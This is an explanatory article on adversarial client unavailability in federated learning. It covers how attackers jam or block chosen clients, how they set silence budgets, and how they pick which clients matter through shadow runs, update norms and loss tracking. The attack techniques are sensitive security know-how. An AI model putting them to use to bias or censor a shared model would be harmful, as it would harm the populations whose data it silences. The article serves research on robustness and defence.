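# Adversarial client unavailability in federated learning and its effect on convergence

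## Federated learning and the loss of chosen participants

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stay with many separate owners. Each owner, called a *client*, may be a phone or an organisation. It trains the model on its own data and sends a central server only the resulting change to the model, called an *update*. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) introduced the name and the standard algorithm, with phones in mind. Google has since used the method for next-word prediction and emoji suggestions on its Gboard keyboard, and Apple and Meta have also built production systems (Daly, Eichner and colleagues, *Federated Learning in Practice*, 2024). Researchers call training across huge numbers of phones *cross-device*, and training among roughly 2 to 100 organisations *cross-silo*.

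The server depends on machines it does not control, and some updates never arrive. This usually happens by chance, but in adversarial client unavailability, someone deliberately chooses which clients are missing.

### One round of training

Training runs in *rounds*. Out of M clients in all, the server asks K to take part in a given round; these are the *sampled clients*. In FedAvg (federated averaging), the algorithm of McMahan and colleagues, a round goes like this:

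1. The server samples K clients at random.
2. It sends them the current global model, a long list of numbers written θ.
3. Each client takes several gradient steps on its own data. In each step it works out which small change to θ would most reduce the model's error on a batch of examples, and moves θ a little that way.
4. Each client uploads the result.
5. The server averages what it receives, giving more weight to clients with more data, and the average becomes the next global model.

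Clients take several local steps per round to limit communication. McMahan and colleagues needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds this way than with a method that takes one gradient step per round. The models are small. *Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (Bonawitz, Eichner and colleagues, 2019), an account of Google's production system, describes a next-word model with about 1.4 million parameters that took 3,000 rounds over five days to train, with data from 1.5 million users. Five years later, Daly and colleagues still put the reliable range at millions of parameters, far below the size of a modern language model.

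Local steps have a price. A client that trains for long on its own data drifts towards the model that suits those data and away from the one that suits everybody. FedProx, which Li, Sahu and colleagues (2018) proposed in *Federated Optimization in Heterogeneous Networks*, makes two changes. In place of its own error Fᵢ(θ) alone, client i minimises

Fᵢ(θ) + (λ/2)‖θ − θₜ‖²

where θₜ is the global model it received at the start of the round and λ sets how heavily the client pays for moving away from it. The server also accepts unfinished work from slow clients, where FedAvg would commonly drop them. With λ at zero, ordinary gradient steps and the same amount of work for everyone, FedProx is just FedAvg. In highly heterogeneous settings the changes raised test accuracy by 22 percentage points on average. They do help with a client that answers late or half-done. An update that never arrives is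 another matter, since there is nothing to accept.

### The objective, and why clients differ

The server wants a model that does well on everyone's data together. Formally it minimises a weighted sum of the clients' own objectives,

F(θ) = Σᵢ wᵢFᵢ(θ)

where Fᵢ(θ) is the model's average error on client i's data and the weight wᵢ is usually that client's share of all the data. If every client held a random slice of one big dataset, the Fᵢ would be nearly the same function and it would hardly matter who answered.

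Data differs systematically from client to client. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019), a survey of the field, gives several examples: kangaroos appear only in Australia or in zoos, some emoji are used by one demographic, and people write the same words in different handwriting. Two users may also label the same input differently because their tastes differ, and some clients hold far more data than others. These differences are usually called *heterogeneity*. Most experiments imitate only one kind, by dividing the classes of a standard dataset unevenly among clients. The survey lists the "shape" of real-world differences as an open question.

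Training *converges* when further rounds barely change the global model, wherever it settles. A *stationary point* of F is a model at which the gradient of F is zero, so no tiny change improves F to first order. For neural networks, a stationary point need not be the best model, and theorems about these networks typically guarantee only a small gradient. A *strongly convex* objective is shaped like a bowl whose slope steepens at a fixed rate μ or faster as one moves away from the bottom. It has exactly one stationary point, and a small gradient guarantees that the model is close to it.

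### Why clients go missing

Phones in Google's federated learning system train only while they are idle, charging and on an unmetered network such as Wi-Fi, and they abort as soon as one of those conditions fails. Bonawitz and colleagues reported that, on average, between 6% and 10% of participating devices dropped out because of computation errors, network failures or changes in eligibility. The server therefore invited about 130% of the devices it needed, ignored the stragglers and closed the round once enough had reported. The number of participating devices also varied fourfold over a day in a mostly American population. *FedScale* (2021), a benchmark that replays a week of phone activity from 136,000 users, has the same daily cycle, and each phone is available only for short periods.

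Organisations are more reliable participants, but *Analyzing the Impact of Participant Failures in Cross-Silo Federated Learning* (Stricker, Bermbach and Zirpins, 2025) lists misconfigurations, power cuts and software bugs as causes of failure. Cross-silo federations have few participants, so one failure can remove the only data for some class.

FedAvg needs no modification to handle missing clients because the server averages whatever updates it receives. This is convenient for engineers, but an attacker can exploit it by preventing clients from participating.

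### Ten clients, two of them silent

Suppose a model consists of a single number and is trained by ten clients with equal amounts of data. The best value is 0 for eight of the clients and 10 for the other two. Each client's error is half the squared distance between the model and that client's best value, so the global objective is lowest at the average of the best values, which is 2. In every round, the server samples all ten clients and moves the model part of the way towards the average of the best values of the clients that respond.

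Suppose first that two clients drop out at random in each round. There are 45 possible pairs. In 28 of them, both clients come from the eight typical ones, and the remaining clients average 2.5. In 16, one client of each kind is missing, and the average is 1.25. In the last, both unusual clients are missing, and the average is 0. The mean over all 45 pairs is exactly 2, so the errors in individual rounds cancel on average. The random dropouts add noise and slow training, but a server that reduces its step size as training goes on will still end at 2.

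If an adversary instead silences the same number of clients, two per round, but always the two whose best value is 10, the replies average 0 in every round. The model converges to 0, more smoothly than it did under random dropout. The gradient of the global objective F at 0 is −2, so 0 is not a stationary point of F. It is the optimum for the other eight clients alone. Neither training for longer nor scaling up the eight replies corrects this, because all eight are 0. This shift, which arises because the responding clients are not a random sample, is called *selection bias*.

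If all ten clients had shared the best value 2, silencing any two would have been harmless. The adversary relies on differences between clients and, in real training, also on chance differences between the small batches they compute on.

Even random absence is harmless only when it affects all clients equally. Suppose that nobody is attacking, but each of the two unusual clients responds only half the time, independently, while the other eight always respond. The server's expected average is then about 1.06, and the model settles at that value. *Convergence of Agnostic Federated Averaging* (Rahimi and Kalogerias, 2025) proves the general version for convex objectives. Plain averaging converges under unequal random availability, but to the optimum of an objective that weights clients by how often they participate and how many others participate with them.

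In practice, some clients are more likely to be absent than others. McMahan and colleagues pointed out early on that speakers of American and British English plug in their phones at different times. Bonawitz and colleagues worried that countries where few people have unmetered connections would be underrepresented, though they had not seen this cause trouble in live tests. A deployed system therefore probably has some selection bias even without an attack.

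A client that is missing from training may also be missing when the participants evaluate the model, and anyone who relies on the remaining participants to judge it can then easily miss the damage. Stricker and colleagues trained small image classifiers among four or more simulated organisations and had the one with the most data take part in only two of 20 rounds. On the simpler of their two image datasets, a score computed without the absent participant was higher than one computed with everybody.

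### Silence as a restricted Byzantine attack

In the Byzantine fault model, a long-standing worst-case model in distributed computing, a faulty machine can output anything. A *Byzantine client* in federated learning can send the server arbitrary false updates. *Federated Learning in the Presence of Adversarial Client Unavailability* (Su, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) separates the power to choose which clients to compromise, in the worst possible way and with knowledge of the system's state, from the power to inject false values through them. The paper's adversary has only the first power. After the server samples K clients, the adversary decides which of them will not respond, but it does not falsify the updates that arrive.

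An attacker who can only cut clients off is strictly weaker than one who can also forge updates, but may need much less access. Google's system encrypts network traffic and uses a hardware-backed check to help ensure that only genuine devices take part. Both measures make it harder to forge an update, but they don't prevent a message from being blocked or a phone from losing its connection. Su and colleagues mention battlefields, where an opponent may be able to cut off particular clients but do nothing else to them.

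According to Su and colleagues, the existing guarantees for defences against Byzantine clients do not cover an adversary that silences clients. Some allow the attacker to switch targets from round to round but assume that all clients draw on the same data distribution. Others tolerate differing data but assume that the set of compromised clients is fixed before training begins. Many Byzantine defences also have a more basic problem, because they replace the average with something less sensitive to outliers, such as the median. In the ten-client example, the median of eight 0s and two 10s is 0, so a server that used it would discard the two unusual clients even with no adversary present.

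A given phone will probably take part only once in training a model, so an adversary has to target a type of phone rather than a particular one. If the clients are instead a few organisations, the adversary can repeatedly keep the same one from taking part.

### What the server is allowed to see

Privacy protection often prevents a server from detecting that the clients who vanish are the ones whose updates used to look different. An update can reveal the data behind it. McMahan and colleagues note that in one simple kind of text model, the non-zero entries of the gradient show exactly which words the user typed. *Confidential Federated Computations* (2024) says more generally that basic federated learning leaves private data exposed unless the server combines the updates without seeing them.

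*Secure aggregation* does this cryptographically, showing the server only the sum of the updates. Because phones drop out, the scheme has to recover the sum over the remaining devices without knowing in advance which they will be. *Information Theoretic Secure Aggregation with User Dropouts* (2021) treats this as the particular difficulty that federated learning brings. In the version that Bonawitz and colleagues describe, the devices first set up shared secrets, then upload masked updates, and finally reveal just enough for the server to unmask the total. The sum excludes devices that drop out during the set-up but includes those that drop out after uploading. If too few devices stay to the end, the whole aggregation fails.

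With secure aggregation, the server can detect that a client has stopped responding during a round, but it cannot see what any client has contributed. Defences that inspect or store individual updates therefore conflict with secure aggregation.

### Where the idea came from

Over several years, theorists had relaxed their assumptions about client absence. The earliest analyses assumed that each round used a fresh random sample of clients and that every sampled client responded. Others let clients fail to respond, but with known probabilities. A later group allowed any pattern in which no client was absent for more than E rounds at a time. *A Unified Analysis of Federated Learning with Arbitrary Client Participation* (Wang and Ji, 2022) compares results of this kind, in which the error bound grows with the square root of E but still falls to zero as training continues. The paper's own analysis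 covers several patterns, including *regularized participation*, in which all clients take part equally, though not simultaneously, within each block of P rounds.

Their analysis also puts the effect of absence into one term, the squared gap between the true global gradient and the responding clients' gradient averaged over P rounds. The final error can be zero only if this term vanishes, which is what these assumptions ensured. With ten clients, the gap approaches zero as P grows if two random clients are silent each round, but the squared gap is 4 for every P if the same two are silenced every time.

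An adversary has no reason to limit how long clients stay absent or to let them participate equally often. Su and colleagues observe that a client could stay inactive and then return when it would disturb training. Their preprint, since published in the INFORMS Journal on Computing as *Federated Learning Under Adversarial Silence Attacks*, drops all structural assumptions about who is absent and for how long, and instead limits the share of data that can be silenced in any one round. The published abstract states that simple variants of FedAvg and FedProx converge "to a stationary point". The preprint's theorems are more exact, and show that the gradient falls only to an error that grows with the share of data silenced.

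## Stating what the adversary sees and how many clients it may silence

A claim that a system tolerates 20% silenced clients means little unless we know what the adversary wants, what it knows, when it acts and what the 20% is a fraction of. Researchers specify these differently. The same attack can count as 1.4%, 8.3% or 50%, depending on the budget used to describe it.

### General damage or one target population

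An adversary may want to make the model worse on all data or only on a *target population*, which is one class or group of data. Severi, Jagielski and colleagues (2022) study the second goal in *Network-Level Adversaries in Federated Learning*. Their target is always one class of a standard dataset, and between 9 and 15 of the 60 or 100 clients hold examples of it. They suggest that a government might use such an attack to censor a minority language in a word-prediction model, or a company might use it to change the words associated with a competitor.

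Damage confined to one class is hard to notice in overall accuracy. One of their datasets contains short texts in 14 equally common classes, so a model that fails completely on one class loses at most about seven percentage points.

Su and colleagues give their adversary no particular goal. Their theorems bound the gradient of the global objective F whichever clients go silent, so they cover general damage to the model. A population with 1% of the data has a weight of 1% in F, so a small gradient of F is weak evidence that the model works for that population. Its accuracy has to be measured separately.

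### The adversary moves last

In the model of Su and colleagues, each round has four moves:

1. The server picks K of the M clients uniformly at random.
2. Each sampled client i draws a fresh batch of nᵢ examples from its own data.
3. The adversary decides which of the sampled clients stay silent.
4. The remaining clients train and send their updates, and the server combines them.

At the third move, the adversary has seen every batch that any client has drawn, including the current ones. It also knows which clients took part in each earlier round, and it knows every client's objective and batch size. It doesn't know which clients the server will sample next or which batches they will draw.

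An adversary gains an advantage by choosing which clients to silence after the batches are drawn. Suppose ten clients all have the same best value, 2, but in one round the small batches of five clients point to 1 and those of the other five point to 3. An adversary that sees the batches can silence two of the clients whose batches point to 3, and the remaining eight then average 1.75. If it had to choose the two clients before the draw, the expected average would stay at 2. An adversary that commits early can still exploit lasting differences between clients, but not the random variation in a single round's batches.

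A real attacker is unlikely to see the training batch on every phone. Assuming that it can is reasonable when proving a guarantee, since a bound that holds against an all-knowing adversary also holds against one that knows less. The assumption is much less useful for predicting how much damage to expect. In their main image experiment, Su and colleagues use a weaker adversary, which uses separate runs on similar data to draw up a list of candidates before training begins.

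To bias the model unnoticed, the attack also needs a server that proceeds without the missing clients. *FLINT* (Shuvo, Ashik and Hossain, 2026) describes synchronous training in which the server waits for every selected client before it aggregates. Blocking one client would then stall the whole round and cause an obvious outage instead of quietly biasing the model.

### What an outsider can learn

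Severi and colleagues define three more realistic observers, all of them on the network between the clients and the server:

- With *plain* communication, the adversary reads each client's update. Severi and colleagues don't expect to meet this in practice and use it to find the maximum damage.
- With *encrypted* communication, the adversary can tell which clients take part in each round but can't read what they send. They consider this the typical deployment.
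- With *encrypted communication and a partial view*, it sees the participation of only a fixed subset of clients, for instance 20 out of 60.

All three observers also receive the global model in every round and hold sample data from the target population, so they can check whether the model has improved on the target. Even the encrypted observer can connect improvements with the clients who were present. Severi and colleagues justify access to the model by noting that anyone can join an open federation as a client. But joining gives access in every round only because the server in their protocol sends each new model to all clients. If the server sent the model only to sampled clients, as in the version of FedAvg described earlier, and sampled ten of 60 clients per round, an adversary with one client would see the model in one round out of six.

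Secure aggregation doesn't take the encrypted observer's information away, because that observer never relied on individual updates.

An eavesdropper can also observe the timing of training when the updates are encrypted. In *FLINT*, Shuvo and colleagues used 5G scheduling messages, which a nearby radio receiver can read even when the updates are encrypted. A participating device shows a burst of download, a quiet period while it trains and a burst of upload. From these patterns, they identified the broad type of neural network being trained with an F1 score of 0.93, where 1 is perfect. *FLARE* (2025) reports more than 98% on a similar task with encrypted Wi-Fi traffic.

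This supports the assumption that a listener can tell who is taking part, but it doesn't show that a listener can tell who holds which data. The 5G test also had only three client devices. Phones receive new temporary identifiers when they reconnect, so an adversary who wants to follow the same clients for weeks would have to keep working out which identifiers belong to the same phone.

In *DROPFL*, by Qian, Shen and colleagues, the adversary has already compromised a limited set of clients and controls their upload channels. In the *non-knowledge* setting, it doesn't know how the server combines updates and can only block uploads. In the *partial-knowledge* setting, it can also read but not alter the updates of the clients it controls, which lets it estimate whose data are most valuable. Compared with Severi and colleagues' adversary, which observes encrypted traffic, this one knows much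 more about a few clients but nothing about the rest, and the few it controls may not include any important ones.

### Ways of cutting a client off

An attacker can block traffic at several points. According to Severi and colleagues, jamming a wireless link is hard to defend against, but the attacker has to be near the client, so jamming clients spread over a wide area takes considerable resources. A router is harder to compromise but may carry the traffic of many clients. An attacker can also manipulate internet routing so that traffic passes through a network it controls, or interfere with the protocols that carry the connection. If the clients communicate through a custom relay network, the attacker can target the relays too.

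In *Chained Attacks on Drone-Based Federated Learning*, Sabo, Alkharsh and colleagues (2026) tested one way of silencing clients on real hardware, using small computers in place of drones. They forced two to eight of ten clients off a Wi-Fi network in a round, either before the clients could download the model or while they were training or uploading. The attack worked because the network did not use the available protection for Wi-Fi management messages, and Sabo and colleagues acknowledge this limit on the threat. In a second stage, their attacker logged in with a disconnected client's stolen credentials. Such an attacker can send false updates and is therefore a Byzantine client, so guarantees that cover only silenced clients no longer apply.

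The direction of traffic the attacker blocks also matters. *Jamming Attacks on Federated Learning in Wireless Networks* (Shi and Sagduyu, 2022) considers jamming both the *uplink*, from client to server, and the *downlink*, from server to client. Uplink jamming silences the client. Under downlink jamming, the client misses the new global model, keeps training its old one and still sends the result, so the server averages in an outdated update. The downlink results are therefore not evidence about the effect of silencing clients.

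An experiment on training often doesn't need to reproduce how an attacker physically silences clients. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025), a survey, notes that testers can emulate jamming with drop rates or forced timeouts in each round. But the physical method determines which clients the attacker can reach, so a test that lets the adversary pick any client may assume capabilities that no real attacker has.

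When the attack can start also depends on what the adversary knows. An adversary with perfect knowledge can silence its targets from the first round, while one that has to identify them must first let some training proceed without interference. Severi and colleagues allow 30 rounds for this when the adversary observes encrypted traffic.

### Four ways to set the budget

The per-round limit of Su and colleagues is the *silence budget* ε, the largest fraction of the expected sampled data that the adversary may silence. In each round,

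Σ nᵢ ≤ ε · KN/M

where the sum runs over the silenced clients and N is the number of examples that all M clients together draw per round. KN/M is the amount of data in an average sample. If all clients draw equally large batches, the rule becomes "at most εK silenced clients". With ε at zero, only the server's own random sampling keeps clients out.

Unequal data make the rule less intuitive. Suppose that 100 clients draw 10,000 examples in total, the server samples ten clients and ε is 0.2. The adversary may then silence 200 examples per round. It can never touch a client that draws 300. But it can silence ten clients that draw 20 each, and if those ten happen to be the whole sample, the server receives nothing. (In their main experiments, Su and colleagues always leave at least one client.)

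K should be the number of clients the server invites, not the number it needs. Google's server invites about 30% more clients than it needs, so an adversary could silence 30 of every 130 invited clients, minus those that would drop out anyway, without leaving the server short of updates.

In the attack of Severi and colleagues, the adversary instead chooses a list of clients and silences each one whenever the server samples it. The adversary may revise the list as it learns more. The number of clients it silences in a given round depends on which clients the server samples. The *persistent dropout* attack of Qian and colleagues works the same way.

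Shi and Sagduyu limit the average number of clients jammed per round, because the adversary has limited energy and wants to avoid detection. The number can vary between rounds, for instance reaching four in some rounds while averaging two. A slow client that sends an update only every second round adds half as much to the average as a fast one, because the adversary only needs to jam it in the rounds when it sends. The limit covers all jamming attempts, including those that fail. In one of their experiments, jamming succeeded with a probability between 81% and 97%, depending on the client, so the adversary silenced fewer clients than it tried to jam.

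Qian and colleagues multiply three rates:

dropout rate = selection fraction × compromise fraction × dropout probability

The selection fraction is the share of all clients that the server samples, and the compromise fraction is the share that the adversary controls. The dropout probability is the share of sampled, compromised clients that the adversary silences. Keeping it below 1 makes the attack less conspicuous. The product of these three quantities is the share of *all* clients that the adversary silences in an average round, and dividing it by the selection fraction gives the share of sampled clients.

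The right budget for silencing clients depends on the attacker. A limit on the average number silenced per round suits a battery-powered jammer, and a fixed list of clients suits an attacker who can cut off only those behind a router it controls. The per-round cap used by Su and colleagues doesn't correspond to any particular equipment, so it is convenient for a worst-case guarantee but hard to estimate for a real attacker.

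### Converting one budget into another

Suppose that the adversary has a fixed list of five targets among 60 clients with equal data, and the server samples ten clients per round. Severi and colleagues use these numbers in some of their experiments. Each target has a one-in-six chance of being in the sample, so the adversary silences 5 × 10/60 ≈ 0.83 clients per round on average. The chance that a round contains no target is

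C(55, 10) / C(60, 10) ≈ 0.39

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b clients out of a. About 61% of rounds therefore contain at least one target. (Severi and colleagues use the approximation (1 − 5/60)¹⁰, which would give 58%.) Occasionally the server samples all five targets, and only a cap of five out of ten permits the adversary to silence them all.

| Budget | What it counts | Value for this attack |
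|---|---|---|
| Fixed list | Clients silenced whenever sampled | 5 of 60 (8.3%) |
| Average per round | Mean number of clients silenced | 0.83 |
| Dropout rate of Qian and colleagues | Mean share of all clients silenced | 1.4% |
| Silence budget ε | Largest share of sampled data silenced in any round | 50% |

The 50% figure comes from rounds in which all five targets appear together, which happens only about once in 21,700 rounds. With ε at 0.4, a training run of 200 rounds has a less than 1% chance of ever exceeding the cap. With ε at 0.3, the chance is about a third. An assessor who accepts a small chance of failure can therefore use a lower cap.

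Allouah, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2024), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, give a general formula for this trade-off. They count Byzantine clients, but the calculation concerns only random sampling and applies equally to clients on a silence list. A cap holds in all T rounds with probability at least p if the sample size is at least

ln(T/(1 − p)) / D

where D measures how far the cap lies above the share of listed clients in the whole population. For a cap α and a population share q, D = α ln(α/q) + (1 − α) ln((1 − α)/(1 − q)). Now make the federation a hundred times larger, with 500 targets among 6,000 clients and 1,000 sampled per round. Over 200 rounds, a cap of 12.5% then holds with at least 99% probability. The average is still 8.3%, so most of the gap between the budgets has gone. It is widest when rounds are small, as they are in most of the experiments.

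Without sampling, the gap disappears. Shi and Sagduyu have all ten clients take part in every round. If the adversary always silences the same two, jamming never fails, and the clients have equal data, the figure is 20% under all four budgets.

### Why equal percentages can describe different attacks

A cap can't be converted back into a fixed list. An adversary with ε = 0.5 may silence five of ten sampled clients in every round, six times as many as the fixed list allows on average, and it may choose different ones each time. A guarantee for ε = 0.5 covers the five fixed targets, though it will probably be far too pessimistic about them. But an experiment with five fixed targets doesn't test what an adversary with ε = 0.5 could do.

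A limit on the average number of clients silenced per round doesn't stop the adversary from silencing every client in a single round. With ten clients and an average limit of one per round, it could silence none for nine rounds and all ten in the tenth.

Readers also can't tell from a stated cap how much silencing took place. Su and colleagues report their main image experiment at ε = 0.8, which lets the adversary silence up to eight of the ten sampled clients. But the adversary silences only clients on its candidate list, which has 35 of the 100 clients. A sample contains 3.5 candidates on average, so the typical share silenced is about 35%. In another of their experiments, with very unequal datasets and a cap of 0.9, the share varied from round to round and was sometimes zero.

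The share of clients an adversary silences can also differ from the share of data those clients hold. In one experiment, Sabo and colleagues removed two of ten clients, and those two held about 31% of the training data. This is a 20% attack by number of clients, but if each client trains on all its data in every round, Su and colleagues' ε would have to be at least 0.31 to allow it.

Anyone publishing a test can avoid most of this confusion by listing which clients the server sampled in each round, which of them the adversary silenced, and how much data each sampled client held. Readers can then calculate the budget in any of the four forms.

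## Estimating which clients matter most to training

An adversary that can silence two clients in a round has to choose them before it can know how their absence will affect training. A missing update changes the global model from which every later client starts training. The effect may grow or fade by the end of training, depending on which clients the server samples later, which batches they draw and which clients the adversary silences next.

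In the ten-client example, eight clients had a best value of 0 and two had a best value of 10. Suppose the model has reached its optimum, 2, and the server moves it halfway towards the average reply each round. If the adversary silences the two clients at 10 once, the model drops to 1. If all clients reply from then on, the remaining gap halves each round, and after ten rounds the model is within a thousandth of 2. If the adversary keeps silencing the same two clients, the model approaches 0.

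An adversary cannot know in advance which clients will matter most, but it can estimate this by simulating the training run on similar data. Otherwise, it has to score clients on what they have done so far and assume that the most important ones will stay important.

### Rehearsing the training run

The adversary in Su and colleagues' work uses practice runs, or *shadow executions*, to list candidate clients. The preprint calls these runs "auxiliary experiments".

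In the main experiment, 100 clients hold 500 images each from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. Most of a client's images come from a few classes. The adversary proceeds as follows:

1. For each client, it draws a fresh dataset from the same distribution as the client's own. In the simulation this only takes a different random seed.
2. It trains one model on these data with FedAvg and another with *centered clipping*, and all 100 clients take part in every round. Centered clipping is a defence against Byzantine clients. The server averages the clients' deviations from a reference point after shortening any that exceed a set length.
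3. In the FedAvg run, it adds up the gradients from each client's local steps at rounds 5 and 150, and measures the length (norm) of each sum, gᵢ,₅ and gᵢ,₁₅₀. Apart from the step size, this is the length of the client's update.
4. It ranks the clients by |gᵢ,₁₅₀ − gᵢ,₅| and puts the top 25 on a list.
5. In the centered-clipping run, it does the same with the length of each client's *momentum*, a running average of its gradients. From the 75 clients not yet listed, it adds the ten whose momentum has changed most in length.

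These 35 clients form the candidate list for the real run, which lasts 2,000 rounds. Su and colleagues test the same adversary against servers that use FedAvg or Byzantine defences, which is presumably why the list draws on both kinds of run. The adversary never revises the list, although both measurements come from the first 8% of training.

If the shadow runs use the same settings as the real ones and stop at round 150, the rehearsal takes almost four fifths as many gradient steps as the FedAvg training the adversary wants to disrupt. The shadow FedAvg run takes 100 × 150 × 25 = 375,000 steps and the centered-clipping run another 15,000, while the real FedAvg run, with ten clients per round, takes 500,000. The extra computation hardly matters for LeNet-5, the small image network in this experiment, but it would for a model that took a lot of computation to train.

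The bigger obstacle is that the adversary has to know the data distribution of each of the 100 clients, which is readily available only in a simulation. An adversary might make a fair guess about a few hospitals whose specialities are public. For phones, it could at best guess the distributions of groups, such as users of one language in one region, and practise on made-up members of each group.

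The rehearsal also differs from the run it is supposed to predict. All 100 clients take part in each shadow round, but only ten take part in each real round, so by round 150 the shadow model has learned from ten times as many updates. The adversary also silences no clients in the rehearsal, so once the attack begins, the real model diverges from the shadow model used to make the list.

### A large change in norm is not influence

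Su and colleagues' formula compares only the lengths of gradients, although they describe their rule as finding the clients whose gradients change most. A gradient that reverses direction but keeps the same length therefore counts as unchanged.

The ten-client example shows how badly this rule can fail. A client's gradient there is the model's value minus the client's best value. Suppose the model starts at −4 and ends at 2. The length of the gradient goes from 4 to 2 for the eight typical clients, a change of 2, and from 14 to 8 for the two unusual ones, a change of 6. The rule correctly picks out the unusual clients. If the model instead starts at 18 and ends at 2, the length goes from 18 to 2 for the typical clients, a change of 16, while for the unusual ones it is 8 at both the start and the end. The rule now ranks the unusual clients last, although all the clients' data are the same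 as before and silencing these two would still do the most harm.

The rule may well do better in real networks, which have many parameters, than in one dimension. The preprint doesn't show whether it does, because Su and colleagues never compare their list with 35 clients picked at random under the same budget. They do test an adversary that splits the clients into random groups and silences one group after another for 100 rounds each, but that experiment divides the data differently and uses different batch sizes, so it can't serve as the missing comparison. Their main experiment shows the damage when this adversary silences these clients, but not how much of it comes from the choice of clients.

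Anyone who repeats the experiment could check whether the list is stable by running the shadow execution twice with different seeds. Two random lists of 35 out of 100 clients have about 12 clients in common on average. If the lists from the two runs share hardly more than that, they mostly reflect noise. The journal version, *Federated Learning Under Adversarial Silence Attacks*, has public code, which should make this check easier.

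### Ranking clients by their current updates

An adversary that can read the updates before the server receives them has no need to rehearse. In a second experiment, Su and colleagues train a small text model to predict the next character in Shakespeare's works, with 125 clients of whom the server samples 20 per round. The adversary calculates

‖wᵢ Σ_τ ∇ℓᵢ,τ‖

for each sampled client, where the sum runs over the client's local steps τ and wᵢ is its weight. It then silences clients from the top of the ranking, as far as the budget allows. The calculation costs next to nothing. The access is another matter, since the adversary must see all the sampled clients' updates and hold them back until it has compared them.

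This ranking adapts during training. In the ten-client example, if the model starts at 18, the typical clients have the longest gradients at first, so the adversary uses its budget on the wrong clients. The model still moves down, and once it is below 5, the unusual clients have the longest gradients. The adversary silences them from then on, and the model ends at 0. With a fixed list based on the changes in norm, the adversary would have targeted the wrong clients throughout.

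Ranking clients by the length of their updates ignores direction. If two sampled clients send long updates that point in opposite directions, the updates nearly cancel in the average, so silencing both has little effect. An adversary that wants to push the model in a particular direction would do better to rank clients by how far their updates push it the opposite way.

### Watching the loss on a target population

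The adversary of Severi and colleagues only has to find the clients that matter to its target class. After each round, it uses its sample D* of data from that class to compute

Lₜ = ℓ(fₜ₋₁, D*) − ℓ(fₜ, D*)

where fₜ is the global model after round t and ℓ is its average error, or *loss*. Lₜ is positive if the round made the model better on the target.

If the adversary can read the updates, it replaces fₜ with each client's own trained model and gets a separate score for each client. If the traffic is encrypted, it sees only the combined result and gives every participant in the round the same score. In both cases, a client's final score is the mean over the rounds it took part in, and the adversary lists the clients with the highest scores. The adversary only has to compute the loss on a modest sample, once per round with encrypted traffic and once per participant per round otherwise.

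A shared score reveals little about a client in any one round, but averages over many rounds can begin to distinguish the clients that hold the target class. Suppose that 15 of 60 clients hold it and that the server samples ten clients per round. Rounds that include a given target client contain 3.1 target clients on average, compared with 2.3 for rounds that include a given non-target client. This difference is smaller than the chance variation from round to round. Over 70 rounds, however, each client takes part in about 12, and the averages begin to separate. Severi and colleagues compare the task to group testing, in which a laboratory tests pooled samples and works out from the results who is infected, although a change in loss is a much noisier signal than a laboratory test.

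The table shows how many of the 15 target clients the adversary finds when it names 15 clients. EMNIST here means images of handwritten digits, FashionMNIST contains images of clothing, and DBPedia contains short encyclopedia texts. The figures are averages of four trials, except those for guessing, which are calculated from the numbers of clients.

| Dataset | Clients | Guessing | Updates visible, round 30 | Updates visible, round 70 | Encrypted, round 30 | Encrypted, round 70 |
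|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMNIST | 100 | 2.25 | 14.25 | 14 | 4.75 | 7 |
| FashionMNIST | 60 | 3.75 | 14.75 | 15 | 9 | 11 |
| DBPedia | 60 | 3.75 | 15 | 15 | 10 | 11.75 |

Encryption protects about half of the target clients on EMNIST and only about a fifth on DBPedia. Severi and colleagues suggest that the classes in the harder datasets are more distinct, so the model forgets the target class in rounds without target clients and the loss on that class jumps. That may be right, but the size of the federation could also explain the difference, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects. The EMNIST federation was larger, each client took part less often, and there were 85 other clients to mistake for targets instead of 45.

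The task was also easier than a real one would be. The target class made up 50% or 60% of the target clients' data, and the other clients had none of it. In a real federation, many clients would hold a little of the class, so targets would not be clearly separate from the rest. The scoring also counts a hit whenever a listed client holds the class, whether or not its updates improve the model much.

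The mean could mislead an adversary in two ways. First, it does not account for when a client took part. Models often improve fastest early on, so a client that the server happens to sample then can score highly because of timing alone. Second, once the adversary starts to silence a client, later rounds provide no evidence of what that client's updates would have done. Severi and colleagues let their adversary keep revising its list, but it can learn more only about the clients it has not silenced.

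### How long the adversary has to watch

An adversary can't score a client that has never taken part. If it can read the updates, the least it has to wait is the time until the clients it wants have each appeared once. This is a version of the coupon collector's problem, which asks how many packets one must buy to complete a set of cards. For n clients, m of them sampled per round, k target clients and k_N of those to be found, Severi and colleagues give the expected number of rounds as

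(n/m)(H_k − H_{k−k_N})

where H_j is the harmonic number 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/j, and H₀ is 0.

With n = 60, m = 10 and k = k_N = 15, this is 6 × H₁₅ ≈ 6 × 3.318, or about 20 rounds. Severi and colleagues replace the harmonic number with a logarithm and get 6 ln 15, or about 16, which is too optimistic. The harmonic formula isn't exact either, because it treats an average number of newly seen clients as if it were a probability. Counting properly, with ten different clients in each round, gives

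Σ_{j=1}^{15} (−1)^{j+1} C(15, j) / (1 − C(60−j, 10)/C(60, 10)) ≈ 18.8

rounds. Most of that time goes on the stragglers. By the harmonic formula, the first five target clients turn up within 2.3 rounds and the first ten within 6.2.

On FashionMNIST, an adversary that could read the updates had found 9 of the 15 target clients after five rounds and 12 after ten. These counts are close to the 9.0 and 12.6 target clients expected to have taken part at least once by then. So when updates are visible, the adversary recognises nearly every target client the first time that client takes part, and only the server's sampling delays it.

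When traffic is encrypted, Severi and colleagues consider an adversary that instead works by elimination. If a round brings no improvement on the target, the adversary rules out all ten participants as target clients. Such rounds are rare. Severi and colleagues put the chance that a round has no target client at about (1 − 15/60)¹⁰, or 5.6%, though the exact figure is 4.2%. They calculate that the adversary needs 26 rounds on average to raise the share of target clients among its remaining suspects from 25% to only 30%.

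The averaging method does far better than this analysis suggests. In the two federations of 60 clients, between 60% and 67% of the listed clients were target clients at round 30. Waiting longer would improve the list further, but the model would keep learning the class that the adversary wants it to miss. Severi and colleagues therefore wait only 30 rounds, after which the list often improved little.

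### Shapley values

Scores that assess clients one at a time can miss clients that matter jointly. Suppose two clients hold the only examples of some class, and either client's examples are enough for the model to learn it. Removing just one of them changes nothing, so both get a score of zero. But an adversary that silences both removes the class from training.

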